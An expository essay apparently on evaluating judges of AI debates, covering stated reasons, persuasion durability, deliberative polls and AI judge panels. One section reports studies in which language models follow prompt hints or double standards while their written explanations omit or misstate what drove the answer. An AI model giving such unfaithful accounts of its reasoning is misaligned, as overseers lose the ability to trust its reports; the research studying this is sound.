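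Judges who relied on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for everyone else. This advantage came mainly from one story, so it is weak grounds for steering judges towards physical evidence.

| Story | Cited physical evidence | Cited something else |
|---|---|---|
| The Diamond Necklace | 29 of 34 correct (85%) | 4 of 16 (25%) |
| Our Quarterback Is Missing | 12 of 19 correct (63%) | 31 of 41 (76%) |

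In the necklace story, heel marks in the carpet pointed to the culprit, so judges who noticed them usually got the answer. In a second story, judges who cited physical evidence were slightly less accurate. Physical evidence looked better in the overall comparison because only three judges cited it in the remaining two stories, which were the hardest.

Judges who gave any of the common types of reason were no less likely than average to side with the manipulated debater. Among all judges who read a manipulated debate and explained their verdict, 62% sided with that debater. The figure was 69% for judges who cited physical evidence, 67% for opportunity and 62% for behaviour. Only 2 of the 8 judges who pointed to inconsistencies did so, but eight people are too few to support a conclusion, and all of them had read the easiest story.

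In a debate where one side had been artificially lengthened, a judge wrote that this side was more persuasive because it mentioned a colonel's baggy suit with large pockets. A coder would classify that reason as evidence, but it doesn't show whether the extra length helped. Another judge was unusually frank about a suspect: "I can identify with porter 3's demeanor. So I'm being biased." Judges may find it harder to admit party loyalty on a political issue than an affinity with a stranger in a puzzle.

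### Whether an AI judge's reasoning reflects its verdict

Language models usually write out their reasoning before answering, but an AI judge's written reasoning may not reveal what drove its verdict. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reports that Turpin and colleagues (2023) and Chen and colleagues (2025) found that models often followed a hint in the prompt without mentioning it in their reasoning. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) describes similar tests, in which suggesting a wrong answer or reordering the options changed a model's answer, but the model's explanation did not mention the suggestion or the reordering.

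Other 2025 work covered in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* found that a model's written reasoning tends to be more faithful, meaning closer to what determined the answer, when the model can't solve the problem without it. This offers little reassurance about judges' stated reasons in political debates, since a model can favour or oppose a carbon tax without working anything out.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, are more optimistic. They reason that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in a similar case. They took 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases, mostly about health, business and ethics, and had other models predict each model's answer to the second case, with and without its explanation of the first. They measured the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

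gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If predictors are right 80% of the time without the explanation and 84% with it, the explanation removes 4 of every 20 errors, a gain of 20%. The actual gains ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanations also helped predictors more than other models' explanations of the same answers, even when the other models were stronger. Nisbett and Wilson's participants had no such advantage over outsiders, so models may have some access to their own criteria.

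But in 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car continue into four men and swerving into four women. It let the car continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers mirrored the question by swapping the men and the women, it swerved into the men, revealing a double standard that the stated principle had hidden.

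Legal verdicts show a similar gap. In *Cited but Not Consulted*, Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026) asked seven open-weight models to name the law or precedent behind each verdict, then replaced it with an unrelated one without changing the facts. The models had named the correct authority at least two-thirds of the time, yet the replacement changed at most 22% of verdicts on one set of cases and between 30% and 77% on the others. Some unchanged verdicts may be justified, because the facts can support the same verdict under either authority, but a citation alone is poor evidence that the model relied on it.

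### Checking a reason by changing the facts

Stated reasons are still useful because we can draw predictions from them. If a judge says that cost decided the verdict, a large enough change in the cost should change it. *Position* (2026), a paper on making language models more consistent, describes how to check this for models by altering the factors cited as decisive in their reasoning and seeing whether the answer changes. *JPO* (2026), on predicting criminal judgments, also requires the verdict to change in the expected direction.

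Suppose the cost given in the carbon-tax debate is $900 a year for a typical household. Robert votes against the tax and writes that families can't afford it. The experimenter asks what cost he would accept, and he says anything below $300. He then reads a version of the debate that differs only in the cost, which is now $100, and in any sentences that depended on the old figure. By his own account, he should now vote for the tax.

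If Robert doesn't switch his vote, that is evidence against his stated reason, but it isn't conclusive. He may not believe the new figure, may have a second, unstated objection, or may want to be consistent with his first vote. Suppose 60% of judges who were moved by cost would switch, compared with 10% of those who weren't, and the experimenter initially gives a 50% probability that cost moved Robert. If he doesn't switch, the odds are multiplied by 0.4/0.9, or 0.44, and the probability falls to 31%. If he does, it rises to 86%.

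With many judges, the experimenter can account for those who change their minds for no particular reason. After the first verdict, the experimenter shows the lower cost to a random half of the judges who opposed the tax, and shows the other half a change that should hardly matter, such as a start date three months later. The table shows how many might switch to supporting the tax.

| Reason given for opposing the tax | Cost falls to $100 | Start date changes | Difference in points |
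|---|---|---|---|
| Household cost | 30% | 6% | 24 |
| Government power | 10% | 6% | 4 |

Lowering the cost reduces opposition to the tax by 20 percentage points more among judges who cited cost than among judges who cited government power, so the stated reasons contain information about what matters to each group. Detecting that difference 80% of the time would take about 320 judges who opposed the tax, half giving each reason. But 70% of the judges who cited cost still oppose the tax when it costs almost nothing. The experimenter can ask these judges for their reasons again and test the new ones. If a judge still opposes the tax after each stated objection is addressed, something else is probably driving the verdict.

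The unstated influence need not be party loyalty, so the experimenter also has to change an identity cue. A third group could read the original debate, with the cost still at $900, plus a true statement that two former leaders of the right-wing party support the tax. If many of the judges who cited cost switch, they left something that mattered to them out of their explanations, though not necessarily loyalty.

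*Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) proposes a similar test for AI judges, in which researchers keep the evidence fixed, change a cue that should be irrelevant, and check whether the verdict and the explanation both stay the same. The result would be most revealing if the verdict flipped with the party label while the explanation was still about household costs.

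## Asking judges again after a delay

Judges usually explain a verdict just after giving it, when they may still be annoyed with one debater or pleased with the other. An experimenter can wait days or weeks and ask for the verdict again. A verdict that came from party feeling should weaken as the feeling fades, while one that came from thinking through the arguments seems more likely to last. But people also forget good arguments, and party loyalty can last for years. The evidence on how long persuasion lasts comes from advertising, journalism, canvassing and conversations with a single AI, not from AI debates.

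### The retained share

The experimenter randomly assigns judges to read the carbon-tax debate or no debate, then collects verdicts from both groups on the same two dates. Suppose the groups support the tax at these rates:

| | Read the debate | No debate | Effect in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| First verdict | 62% | 50% | 12 |
| A month later | 56% | 51% | 5 |

The retained share is the later effect divided by the first one:

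5 / 12 = 42%

The judges who saw no debate show which changes would have happened anyway. If fuel prices had fallen during the month and added 7 points to support in both groups at the second date, support among the debate's readers would have risen from 62% to 63%, and the debate's effect would appear to have lasted in full. But support in the control group would have been 58%, so only 5 points of the effect would have remained.

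A retained share is a ratio of two effects, and it is much less certain than either of them. With 1,000 judges in each group and a correlation of 0.5 between their first and second verdicts, its 95% confidence interval would run from about 6% to 74%. The experimenter should therefore report both effects in points as well as the ratio.

The 42% also doesn't measure the share of persuaded judges who stayed persuaded. Support among the debate's readers could fall from 62% to 56% because 6 judges in 100 stopped supporting the tax, or because 16 stopped and 10 started. Counting individual switches in both groups would show whether the debate's readers changed their minds more often than people who read nothing.

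### Consistency, dropout and events in between

Robert may repeat his verdict a month later because he remembers giving it. To measure how much this matters, the experimenter can skip the first question for a random half of each group. Suppose that, among judges asked only at the end of the month, 54% of those who read the debate support the tax, compared with 51% of the others. The later effect is then 3 points instead of 5, so giving a first verdict accounts for the other 2. Without a first verdict, the retained share is 25%. The experimenter also shouldn't remind judges of their first verdicts, since many people in the Swedish experiments accepted even a falsified answer as their own.

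Some judges won't take the second survey. If 70% of each group return and the effect among them is 5 points, but the debate has no lasting effect on the missing 30%, the true later effect is 3.5 points and the retained share is 29%. The experimenter can report 29% as a cautious estimate. Unequal dropout is worse, because if right-leaning judges who disliked the debate refuse the second survey, support for the tax among the remaining readers will rise without anyone changing their mind. The experimenter should at least calculate the first effect using only the judges who answered both surveys.

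The control group deals with events that affect everyone equally, but reading a debate may make people notice news about the tax or bring it up at dinner. Whatever they learn that way becomes part of the debate's later effect. Asking both groups what they have read and discussed would show how different their months were. (Organising discussions during the interval would test deliberation, not delay.)

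### How long persuasion by people lasts

The effects of political advertising can wear off within days. Gerber, Gimpel, Green and Shaw (2011) studied television ads for the governor of Texas, Rick Perry, in a randomised field experiment. According to a summary by J-PAL, a research network that promotes randomised trials, Perry's standing was 4.73 percentage points higher in weeks when the ads aired. The following week, the effect was −0.17 points, or effectively zero. Advertising in the 2000 presidential election also lost most of its effect quickly, although some of the effect lasted at least six weeks.

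The effects of written arguments have lasted longer. Coppock, Ekins and Kirby (2018), in *The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion*, tested five opinion pieces in two experiments, one with members of the elite and one with the general public. Readers' views moved by about half a point on a seven-point scale, and the change lasted at least a month. Their views on other issues barely moved. *Durably reducing transphobia* (Broockman and Kalla, 2016) reports a longer-lasting change from doorstep conversations in South Florida. Canvassers spent about ten minutes encouraging people to take someone else's perspective, and prejudice against transgender people was lower for at least three months.

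An AI debate is more like an op-ed than a television ad, so it seems plausible that its effect would last a month. But these experiments differ in more than how much thought they demanded. Voters hear about a governor throughout a campaign, and rival messages may wipe out an ad's effect, whereas few op-ed readers would encounter so many rival messages.

The choice of delay can change the conclusion. *Repeated Messaging Increases the Durability of Political Persuasion* describes a study of 2,588 people who read one or three messages about climate change. A week later, 32% of the effect remained after one message and 83% after three, although three messages had not persuaded people more in absolute terms. By eight weeks the difference had disappeared, and only 6% to 8% of participants remained persuaded. An experimenter who stopped after a week would have concluded that repetition makes persuasion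 last. Asking different random groups of judges after a day, a week and two months would avoid that mistake without asking anyone too often.

### How long persuasion by AI lasts

The most durable result for AI concerns conspiracy theories. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against it over three rounds of conversation, while a control group talked with the model about a neutral topic. In the first experiment, belief on a 100-point scale fell 16.8 points more in the treatment group than in the control group. Costello and colleagues found no significant change from that level after ten days or two months. When they assumed that the 14% who did not complete the follow-up had returned to their original beliefs, the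 effect was still 12.7 points.

In 2026 the journal Science issued an expression of concern about the paper. Phelan explains in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the screening rules in the paper did not match those in the analysis, and that a coding error had added stray rows to the public data. The corrected data that Costello and colleagues posted that September cover 748 people in the first experiment and 1,346 in the second. The accompanying abstract still gives a reduction of about 20% that remained two months later. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan also told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the results in two experiments (*Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*). The errors are therefore a weak reason to doubt the main finding.

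Changes in policy views have been less durable. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had language models argue for political positions in conversations with British adults. A month later, they recontacted people who had talked with GPT-4o and found that 36% of the immediate effect remained in one set of conversations and 42% in another. GPT-4o was also 41% more persuasive in conversation than in a 200-word written message, so the views of a judge who only reads a debate may change less initially.

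Some of the same researchers followed participants for longer in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). People in the UK discussed policy proposals by text with newer AI models or with human persuaders, including champion debaters and professional canvassers. A control group talked with an AI about a non-political subject. In September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations, 2,782 participants rated the proposals again.

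| Persuader | Effect at first | Effect 5–10 months later | Retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 points | 1.9 (0.4 to 3.3) | 14% |
| People | 7.3 points | 0.4 (−1.1 to 1.9) | 5% |

Based on the 95% confidence intervals in brackets, either AI or people could have kept as much as a quarter of their initial effect, so the data don't establish that AI persuasion fades more slowly. AI was still 1.5 points more persuasive than people in absolute terms. In a separate experiment, AI raised more money for a charity than canvassers did, but about four and a half months later neither had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

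Together, the two sets of policy experiments suggest that persuasion fades quickly at first and more slowly later. If an effect fell to 40% of its size every month, about 1% would remain after five months and almost none after ten, well below 14%. The comparison is rough because the experiments used different models and prompts.

Debate verdicts on a carbon tax would probably behave more like these policy views than like conspiracy beliefs. Costello and colleagues had the AI answer each person's own evidence on a factual question. Most debates aren't tailored to the judge, and views on a tax also depend on values. None of these experiments had a second AI argue the other side. A judge who has already heard the best reply to an argument may have less reason to abandon that argument later, or may have more trouble remembering which side won.

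### When persuasion grows

Delay sometimes makes a message more persuasive, which psychologists call the sleeper effect. Kumkale and Albarracín (2004), in *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion*, trace the idea to research on American soldiers in the Second World War, which found that an army propaganda film had changed opinions more after nine weeks than after five days. The usual explanation is that a discounting cue, such as a distrusted source, weakens the effect of a convincing message at first, but people later remember the arguments without connecting them to the source.

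Researchers long disputed whether the sleeper effect was reliable. In their meta-analysis, Kumkale and Albarracín found that persuasion grew over time when both the arguments and the discounting cue had a strong initial impact. It grew more if people were able and motivated to think about the message, and if they learned about the source after receiving it.

Suppose Robert finds Debater A's rebate convincing, then reads that the left-wing party devised it and votes against the tax. A month later, he remembers the rebate but not whose idea it was, and he supports the tax. His second verdict is closer to the one he would have given without the party label. Laura may move the other way if the label had made a weak argument seem better to her.

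An experimenter can test whether party influence fades by asking the judges of the original and stripped transcripts again a month later. The ideology gap was 40 points with the identity cues and 28 without them. If the gaps are 31 and 28 the second time, the effect of the cues has fallen from 12 points to 3, so 25% of it remains. Because the experimenter assigned the cues at random, this fall is better evidence of fading party influence than a change in the overall verdict. Detecting a 9-point fall 80% of the time would require about 3,500 judges who answer both times, if the correlation between their first and second verdicts is again 0.5.

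But the sleeper effect may be rare in ordinary debates. In 17 experiments that Kumkale and Albarracín describe, it appeared mostly when the cue came after the message, whereas a debater can mention a party at any point. Robert also knew which party supported a carbon tax before he read the debate, and he will still know a month later.

Forgetting can also make a judge's later verdict worse. *Nevertheless, partisanship persisted*, a study of warning labels on fake news, found that the warnings helped briefly but that partisan bias returned with time. It suggests the sleeper effect as a possible reason, meaning that people remember the story but forget the warning. A rebuttal in a debate works much like a warning. If Debater B invents a cost figure and Debater A exposes it, Robert may reject the figure that day but repeat it to a friend three weeks later. His first verdict would then be better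 than his delayed one.

### Forgetting or cooling off

Suppose the debate's effect has fallen from 12 points to 5. The debate may have stirred judges up, and they may have since calmed down. *The Persistence of Survey Experimental Treatment Effects* suggests two other explanations for fading effects in survey experiments. People may forget the information, or they may first give the answer they think the researchers want and later feel less pressure to do so. Such pressure seems less likely in a debate, where two sides argue and no answer would obviously please the researchers.

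Re-reading the transcript can help separate these possibilities. A month after the debate, the experimenter randomly assigns the judges who read it to answer from memory or after re-reading either the original or the version without identity cues. Support in the control group is still 51%.

| How the judges answer | Support for the tax | Effect in points |
|---|---|---|
| From memory | 56% | 5 |
| After re-reading the original | 61% | 10 |
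| After re-reading the stripped version | 60% | 9 |

Here, re-reading the original debate restores 5 of the 7 lost points, and reading the arguments without the party names restores 4, so most of the decay was forgetting. If only the original debate restored the effect, the party cues would be the more likely cause. If neither version did, the judges may have cooled off or thought of better objections. Some of the control group should read the debate for the first time on the same day, to check whether it has gone out of date.

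Re-reading a debate can itself affect judges' views, because people tend to find a statement more believable when they have seen it before. *The Trajectory of Truth*, a study of this illusory truth effect, describes several theories with conflicting predictions about whether it grows or shrinks as the gap between readings gets longer. In a debate, repetition makes both sides' claims more believable, so much of the effect may cancel out.

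A verdict given straight after re-reading the debate is also an immediate reaction that includes party feeling, so the experimenter can wait again before asking for one. *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* reports an experiment on messages that prepare people to resist misleading claims about climate science. The researchers repeated the message to some participants after about 10 days and tested them after 30. Judges could follow the same schedule, re-reading the debate on day 10 and giving their verdict on day 30. They would remember more of the debate because they had re-read it, but would also have had time to calm down.

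### Decay by congenial side

Asking again after a delay can also show whether judges keep the changes that suit their party and lose the ones that don't. This requires two debates, one with a stronger case for the tax and one with a stronger case against it. Each party then has some judges who moved towards the side their party favours and some who moved away from it, so a difference in memory between the parties would not distort the result. Suppose the effects, averaged over both parties, look like this:

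| Direction of the change | At first | A month later | Retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towards the congenial side | 12 points | 9 points | 75% |
| Away from the congenial side | 12 points | 3 points | 25% |

These judges have drifted back to their party's position. Party loyalty could explain this, but Robert may also find arguments against the tax easier to remember because they fit what he already knew. If he follows news outlets that favour his party, he will also have heard more of those arguments during the month. Re-reading can help distinguish these explanations too. If it restores the full 12 points in the second row, judges had forgotten the arguments against their party's position but were still willing to accept them.

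Judges' changes towards the side their party favours might instead fade faster. That would fit a debate that briefly roused party feeling, and would be a good reason to wait before collecting verdicts. If changes in both directions faded equally, that would suggest ordinary forgetting. In the repeated-messaging study, climate messages affected members of both parties about equally, but the study tested messages on only one side of the issue.

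### Why a lasting verdict may not be a reflective one

Kumkale and Albarracín explain that, according to two influential theories of persuasion, people who think carefully about a message's arguments are more likely to stay persuaded. But a lasting opinion didn't necessarily come from careful thought. Hackenburg and colleagues pointed out that the AI's long, rapid messages in their 2026 experiments may have given people less opportunity to question its claims. If so, the two theories imply that the AI's effects might have faded faster than those of human persuaders, but the researchers saw no sign of this.

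A verdict can also last because it has become part of the judge's identity. Robert votes against the tax, tells his friends about it and begins to think of himself as someone who fights carbon taxes. If he is asked again in a year, he will give the same answer with more conviction, even though he hasn't thought about it any further.

A single judge's repeated verdict is weak evidence that the judge reflected. Suppose that after a month judges repeat 80% of reflective verdicts and 60% of identity-driven ones. If the experimenter starts by thinking the two kinds equally likely, a repeated verdict raises the chance that it was reflective from 50% to only 57%, and a changed verdict lowers it to 33%. Nobody has measured the real rates, and party loyalty is so stable that judges might repeat identity-driven verdicts more often than reflective ones.

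It would help to ask judges at both dates for the probability that the tax would cut emissions, as well as for a verdict. Suppose Robert was persuaded that it would and voted for it. If his probability later returns to where it started but his vote stays the same, he now has some other reason for his vote. After the second verdict, judges can also list the arguments they remember. A judge who remembers none may still have a well-founded opinion, since people often keep a conclusion after forgetting how they reached it. Changing the household cost again, as in the earlier test, would show whether the verdict still responds to facts.

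The experimenter can also tell a random half of the judges that other members of their party will see their first verdict, and tell the rest that it will stay private. If the public verdicts last longer, but only when they favour the side that suits the judge's politics, loyalty is probably helping to preserve them. If they last longer whichever side they favour, judges may just dislike contradicting themselves in front of others.

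Delay also gives judges only part of what they need for a reflective verdict. They have more time, but they have less information than on the day of the debate and may have spent the month hearing from only one side. The procedure does not make them think about the carbon tax between the two surveys. An AI judge that keeps no memory between conversations cannot take the test, because a month later it would be reading the debate as if for the first time.

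## Using long deliberation as the standard for quick verdicts

A panel that deliberates for several days gets new information and hears from people who disagree, unlike judges who just wait a month. An experimenter can treat the panel's conclusion as an estimate of the reflective verdict and check how often quick judges reach the same one. Most of the evidence on long deliberation comes from political events with no AI debaters. One AI debate experiment let judges discuss their verdicts, but only for a few minutes.

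### Running the comparison

The experimenter draws a random sample of debates, since hand-picked ones might be unusually easy or partisan. Quick judges read each transcript once and vote. A panel from the same population spends a long weekend on the same questions. Its members read briefings that advisers from both parties have checked, talk in moderated small groups, question experts who disagree, and then vote in private. The match is the share of quick verdicts that agree with the panel's majority.

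Panel members should also judge the debates quickly before the weekend starts, because only they can show how deliberation changes an individual's verdict. But some may stick to their first answer to be consistent, so the experimenter also needs quick verdicts from people outside the panel.

It isn't obvious whether the panel should read the AI debate. A misleading argument in the debate may fool the panel as well as the quick judges, but if the panel doesn't read it, the two groups may disagree only because they saw different evidence. Giving the transcript to a random half of the panels would show how much it changes their verdicts.

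Small panels are unreliable on close questions. Suppose 55% of the public would support the tax after deliberating. If members' votes were independent, a random panel of 13 would have a majority against the tax 36% of the time, compared with about 16% for a panel of 101 and 1% for a panel of 501.

### The reliability ceiling

Even a perfect quick judge would sometimes disagree with a panel, because panels make mistakes. To estimate how often, the experimenter gives the same yes-or-no questions to two independent panels. If each panel reaches the underlying reflective verdict with probability p, and they err independently, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

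agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

Solving for p gives

p = (1 + √(2 × agreement − 1)) / 2

If the panels agree 85% of the time, p is about 0.92. A quick judge who always gave the reflective verdict would therefore match a single panel about 92% of the time, so real judges should be compared with that ceiling.

The experimenter can also correct a match for the panel's errors. Suppose quick judges match the panel 80% of the time. If their mistakes are unrelated to the panel's, the share of their verdicts that are reflective is

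(0.80 − 0.08) / (0.92 − 0.08) = 0.86

With only 100 questions, the 95% confidence interval around 85% agreement runs from about 78% to 92%, so the ceiling could be anywhere from 87% to 96%. A match of 88% might be at the ceiling or well below it.

The assumption that panels err independently is a bigger problem. Two panels that read the same slanted briefing, and were misled on the same 10 questions in every 100, could agree every time. The formula would then give each panel an accuracy of 100%, when the true figure was 90%. Each panel should therefore have a different team to write its briefing and choose its experts. The equation also has a second solution, 8%, because two panels that were nearly always wrong would agree just as often as two that were nearly always right. Agreement measures how repeatable a panel's verdict is, so trusting the verdict requires other evidence.

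### Separate matches for left and right

An overall match can hide a large difference between left-leaning and right-leaning judges. The choice of standard matters too, since the two sides may still disagree after deliberating. Suppose the results look like this:

| Quick judges | Match with the whole panel | Match with panel members on their own side |
|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning | 84% | 86% |
| Right-leaning | 64% | 82% |

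Right-leaning judges score 20 points worse than left-leaning judges when the experimenter compares them with the whole panel. Most of that difference disappears when they are compared with right-leaning people who deliberated, because those people also often disagree with the panel's majority, even after a weekend to think. The second column, which compares judges with deliberators from their own side, is closer to the definition of a reflective verdict. It needs a separate reliability ceiling for each side because half a panel is less reliable than a whole one.

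The direction of the mismatches also matters. Right-leaning judges differ from right-leaning panel members on 18 questions in 100. If the judges took their party's side on 15 of those 18, party loyalty is a plausible cause. But judges who had heard only their own side's arguments would produce the same pattern, so another group should read the panel's briefing without attending the weekend.

### What deliberative polls have found

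The closest thing to such a panel is a Deliberative Poll, in which researchers survey a random sample of people, bring them together to deliberate, and survey them again. Luskin, Fishkin and Jowell describe the first one in *Considered Opinions*. In April 1994, 301 people from across Britain spent a weekend in Manchester discussing crime. They spent four and a half hours in small groups and three hours with experts on Saturday, then questioned MPs from the three main parties on Sunday.

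Average opinion changed significantly on 35 of 52 questions. On a five-point scale, support for sending more offenders to prison fell from 3.68 to 3.19. Average support for the death penalty barely changed, but 42% of participants changed their answer. Participants also learned a good deal. For example, the share who knew that Britain had the largest prison population in Western Europe rose from 50% to 80%.

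Luskin and colleagues wanted to show that learning drove the changes. On four of five topics, participants who got all seven factual questions right at the end had moved further in the group's overall direction than those who got none right, by about 7% to 10% of the scale. But some of the high scorers may have known the answers before the weekend. The event also had no randomly assigned control group. Fishkin later wrote in *Dissensus on Consensus* (Cato Unbound, 2009) that more than two-thirds of the time, opinions change significantly in such events, and that the people who become better informed drive the changes.

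A larger event in Dallas, America in One Room, had a control group. Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021) report in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* that 523 registered voters deliberated for a long weekend in September 2019, while 844 others from the same survey panel only answered the questions. Participants rated 47 proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour). On 26 of these, the parties started far apart, with many members at opposite ends of the scale.

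| Proposal | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Use taxes or other market incentives to cut emissions | 8.0 → 8.2 | 4.2 → 5.2 |
| Admit fewer refugees | 3.3 → 2.4 | 7.1 → 4.7 |
| Raise the federal minimum wage to $15 | 8.3 → 6.3 | 3.3 → 2.6 |
| Adopt a Green New Deal | 8.1 → 7.9 | 3.5 → 3.0 |

The parties moved closer together on 22 of the 26 proposals, and on 20 the narrowing was significant compared with the control group, which hardly changed. They moved further apart on the Green New Deal, though that could be chance.

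The question in the first row is similar to the carbon-tax debate. Democrats' considered view was almost the same as their initial one, so a quick verdict like Laura's would match it. Republicans moved from mild opposition to just above the midpoint, so a quick verdict like Robert's would count as a mismatch. But their final average was only 5.2, and another panel of Republicans might easily have ended below the midpoint. The experimenter should report mismatches separately when the considered average is this close to the midpoint.

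The weekend combined several treatments. The briefings did not link proposals to parties or candidates, so removing identity cues may explain some of the change. Participants also came to like the other party more, rating it 13 to 14 points higher on average. Fishkin and colleagues say people who only received information changed their views little or not at all in earlier experiments that separated the components. That seems to conflict with the idea that learning drives opinion change, unless people learn mainly by discussing what they have read.

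Ten months later, participants' policy views had largely returned to where they started, and the difference from the control group seemed to have disappeared. In *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024) argue that this doesn't undermine the original result, because the purpose was to find out what people think when the issues are fresh and they have engaged with competing arguments. Afterwards, memories fade and people return to their usual friends and news sources. This argument is reasonable for judging a quick verdict, since participants knew more on the last day in Dallas than they did the following July. But it means that a person's considered view depends partly on the setting.

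One possible objection is that the setting favoured the left. Opinion moved left in four of the five policy areas, and a year later Joe Biden led Donald Trump by 28.2 points among participants and 3.8 points in the control group. But opinion moved right on the economy, where Democrats lost much of their enthusiasm for several of their own side's proposals. Fishkin and colleagues attribute the voting difference to participants' greater political engagement.

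Most of this evidence comes from people with a stake in the method. Fishkin originated it in 1988 and has directed or advised the events, and trademark fees support his centre's research, according to the Center for Deliberative Democracy's *What is Deliberative Polling®?* Independent replications would therefore be useful, though the control group's answers are hard to dismiss.

### When deliberation makes groups more extreme

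Discussion among people who already agree can have the opposite effect. Sunstein, Schkade and Hastie (2006), in *What Happened on Deliberation Day?*, had 63 people in Colorado discuss global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. Groups from Boulder, a mostly liberal city, met separately from groups from Colorado Springs, a mostly conservative one. The liberals became more liberal on all three issues and the conservatives more conservative, which widened the gap between the cities. Members of each group also disagreed less with one another after the discussion.

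If an experimenter used panels like these as the standard, a quick judge who voted the party line would closely match the panel from their own side.

Sunstein argues that groups become more extreme because members hear more arguments for the side they already favour and adjust their views to fit in. Fishkin and colleagues reply that Deliberative Polls work against both effects. Random assignment mixes people with different views, and the briefings and expert panels cover both sides. Participants give their final answers in confidential questionnaires, so nobody has to declare a position in front of the group. In *Fishkin and Luskin respond to Lupia part 2*, Fishkin and Luskin add that the deliberation they study is balanced, does not seek consensus and comes before any decision.

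The group-level results support this reply. In Manchester, the small groups' average views moved towards the nearer end of the scale in 46 of 100 cases, counting each group on each topic as one case. *Deliberative Distortions?*, by Luskin, Sood and colleagues, examines the same question with 2,601 such cases from 21 Deliberative Polls. Groups did not routinely become more extreme or more uniform, or move towards the views of their richer, better-educated or male members. If anything, they became very slightly more moderate.

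The two sets of results are compatible, but we can't tell from them which safeguard was responsible, because the Colorado groups differed from the Deliberative Polls in more than one way. An experimenter could find out by giving like-minded and mixed panels the same briefings, experts and private ballots. Suppose 88% of left-leaning members support the carbon tax after deliberating among themselves, compared with 72% of those in mixed panels. The makeup of the panels would then account for the 16-point difference, either through social pressure or through what members told one another. A difference that large would make it hard to call either figure the reflective verdict of the left.

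### Panels of judges in AI debates

Carro and colleagues tested panels on their debates about little-known science. Their best result for people came from combining the separate answers of judges who had read the same debate but not discussed it, with more weight given to judges who said they were more confident. The groups' accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Accuracy under a simple majority vote rose nearly as high, from 43.1% to 62.5%.

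Discussion did not improve accuracy in another condition, where small groups talked for 3 to 10 minutes with a neutral coordinator after reading the debate. Their accuracy was 63.0% before they talked and 62.2% afterwards. This is weak evidence about long deliberation, because the groups had very little time and no briefings or experts, but it suggests that some of a panel's advantage over one quick judge comes from having many votes. The experimenter should therefore compare the panel's majority verdict with the majority verdict of several quick judges, as well as with individual quick verdicts.

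Weighting votes by confidence is riskier on political questions. A judge may be confident about a carbon tax because of expertise or strong party loyalty. If the confidence comes from loyalty, the weighting would give the most partisan judges the most influence.

Carro and colleagues also ran panels of AI judges, again assigning them true or false beliefs. When every judge was a copy of Claude Sonnet 4, outnumbered judges switched to the majority view more often when they were right than when they were wrong. In panels that combined different models with different personas, outnumbered judges switched more often when they were wrong.

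| Panel | Correct minority gave way | Incorrect minority gave way |
|---|---|---|
| 3 copies of one model | 25.8% | 17.7% |
| 7 copies of one model | 16.5% | 8.6% |
| 3 diverse judges | 18.7% | 25.8% |
| 7 diverse judges | 11.1% | 27.8% |

The reversal is clear only for panels of seven. With three judges, it could be chance. Discussion raised the accuracy of the diverse seven-judge panels from 58.3% to 64.3%, while requiring uniform panels of three to reach a consensus lowered theirs from 49.0% to 44.0%. Because the diverse panels varied both model and persona, we can't tell which of the two helped. The judges were also AIs, and people who are outnumbered may not behave the same way. The results are still a reason to mix the panel and collect private votes, as Deliberative Polls do.

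AI can also take part in people's deliberation. In one of Carro and colleagues' conditions, a person discussed the debate with two language models, each arguing for one of the answers. Accuracy went from 54.3% to 57.1%, which could easily be chance. They also describe a 2024 experiment by Shi and colleagues in which people read a debate between several AI personas. Reading the debate didn't change beliefs more than ordinary search results did, though it gave some protection to people strongly prone to bias. Results for pooled answers are more encouraging. Abels and Lenaerts (2025) found that in groups of 2 to 16, mixtures of people and language models were more accurate than either alone.

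An AI moderator could make panels cheaper by answering factual questions or making sure a group covers every argument in the briefing. It could also draft a statement for the group to endorse, but a statement that everyone accepts may leave the question unanswered. Laura and Robert might both agree that a carbon tax should protect poorer households and still vote differently, so members would also need to vote on the tax itself.

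The moderator should not be the same model as the debaters. If a model leans towards the tax, it may argue that side better in the debate and then steer the panel the same way. The quick judges and the panel would then share an error, which would make their verdicts match more often.

### Why a deliberated verdict should count

A high match with the panel's verdict matters only if that verdict deserves some authority. The philosopher John Rawls called judgments "considered" when people make them in conditions that favour good judgment. He set aside judgments people make when they are upset or frightened, or stand to gain from a particular answer. Wanting one's party to win is a lot like standing to gain, so Rawls's test gives a reason to discount an identity-driven verdict. Passing the test doesn't require a weekend in Dallas, since Laura might do it in a quiet half-hour. A panel that deliberates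 for three days might still fail because its members are angry.

Luskin and colleagues offer a more specific standard in *Deliberative Distortions?* A person's full-consideration attitude is the one they would hold with unlimited information and reflection, which Luskin and colleagues take to be the attitude that best fits the person's own values and interests. An attitude is more appropriate the closer it is to that point:

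appropriateness = 1 − |actual attitude − full-consideration attitude|

Suppose Robert's support for the tax is 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, rises to 0.5 after he deliberates, and would be 0.6 if he considered the question fully. Deliberation raises the appropriateness of his attitude from 0.6 to 0.9. On this account, the panel has authority because it helps Robert work out what follows from his own values, even if he never agrees with Laura.

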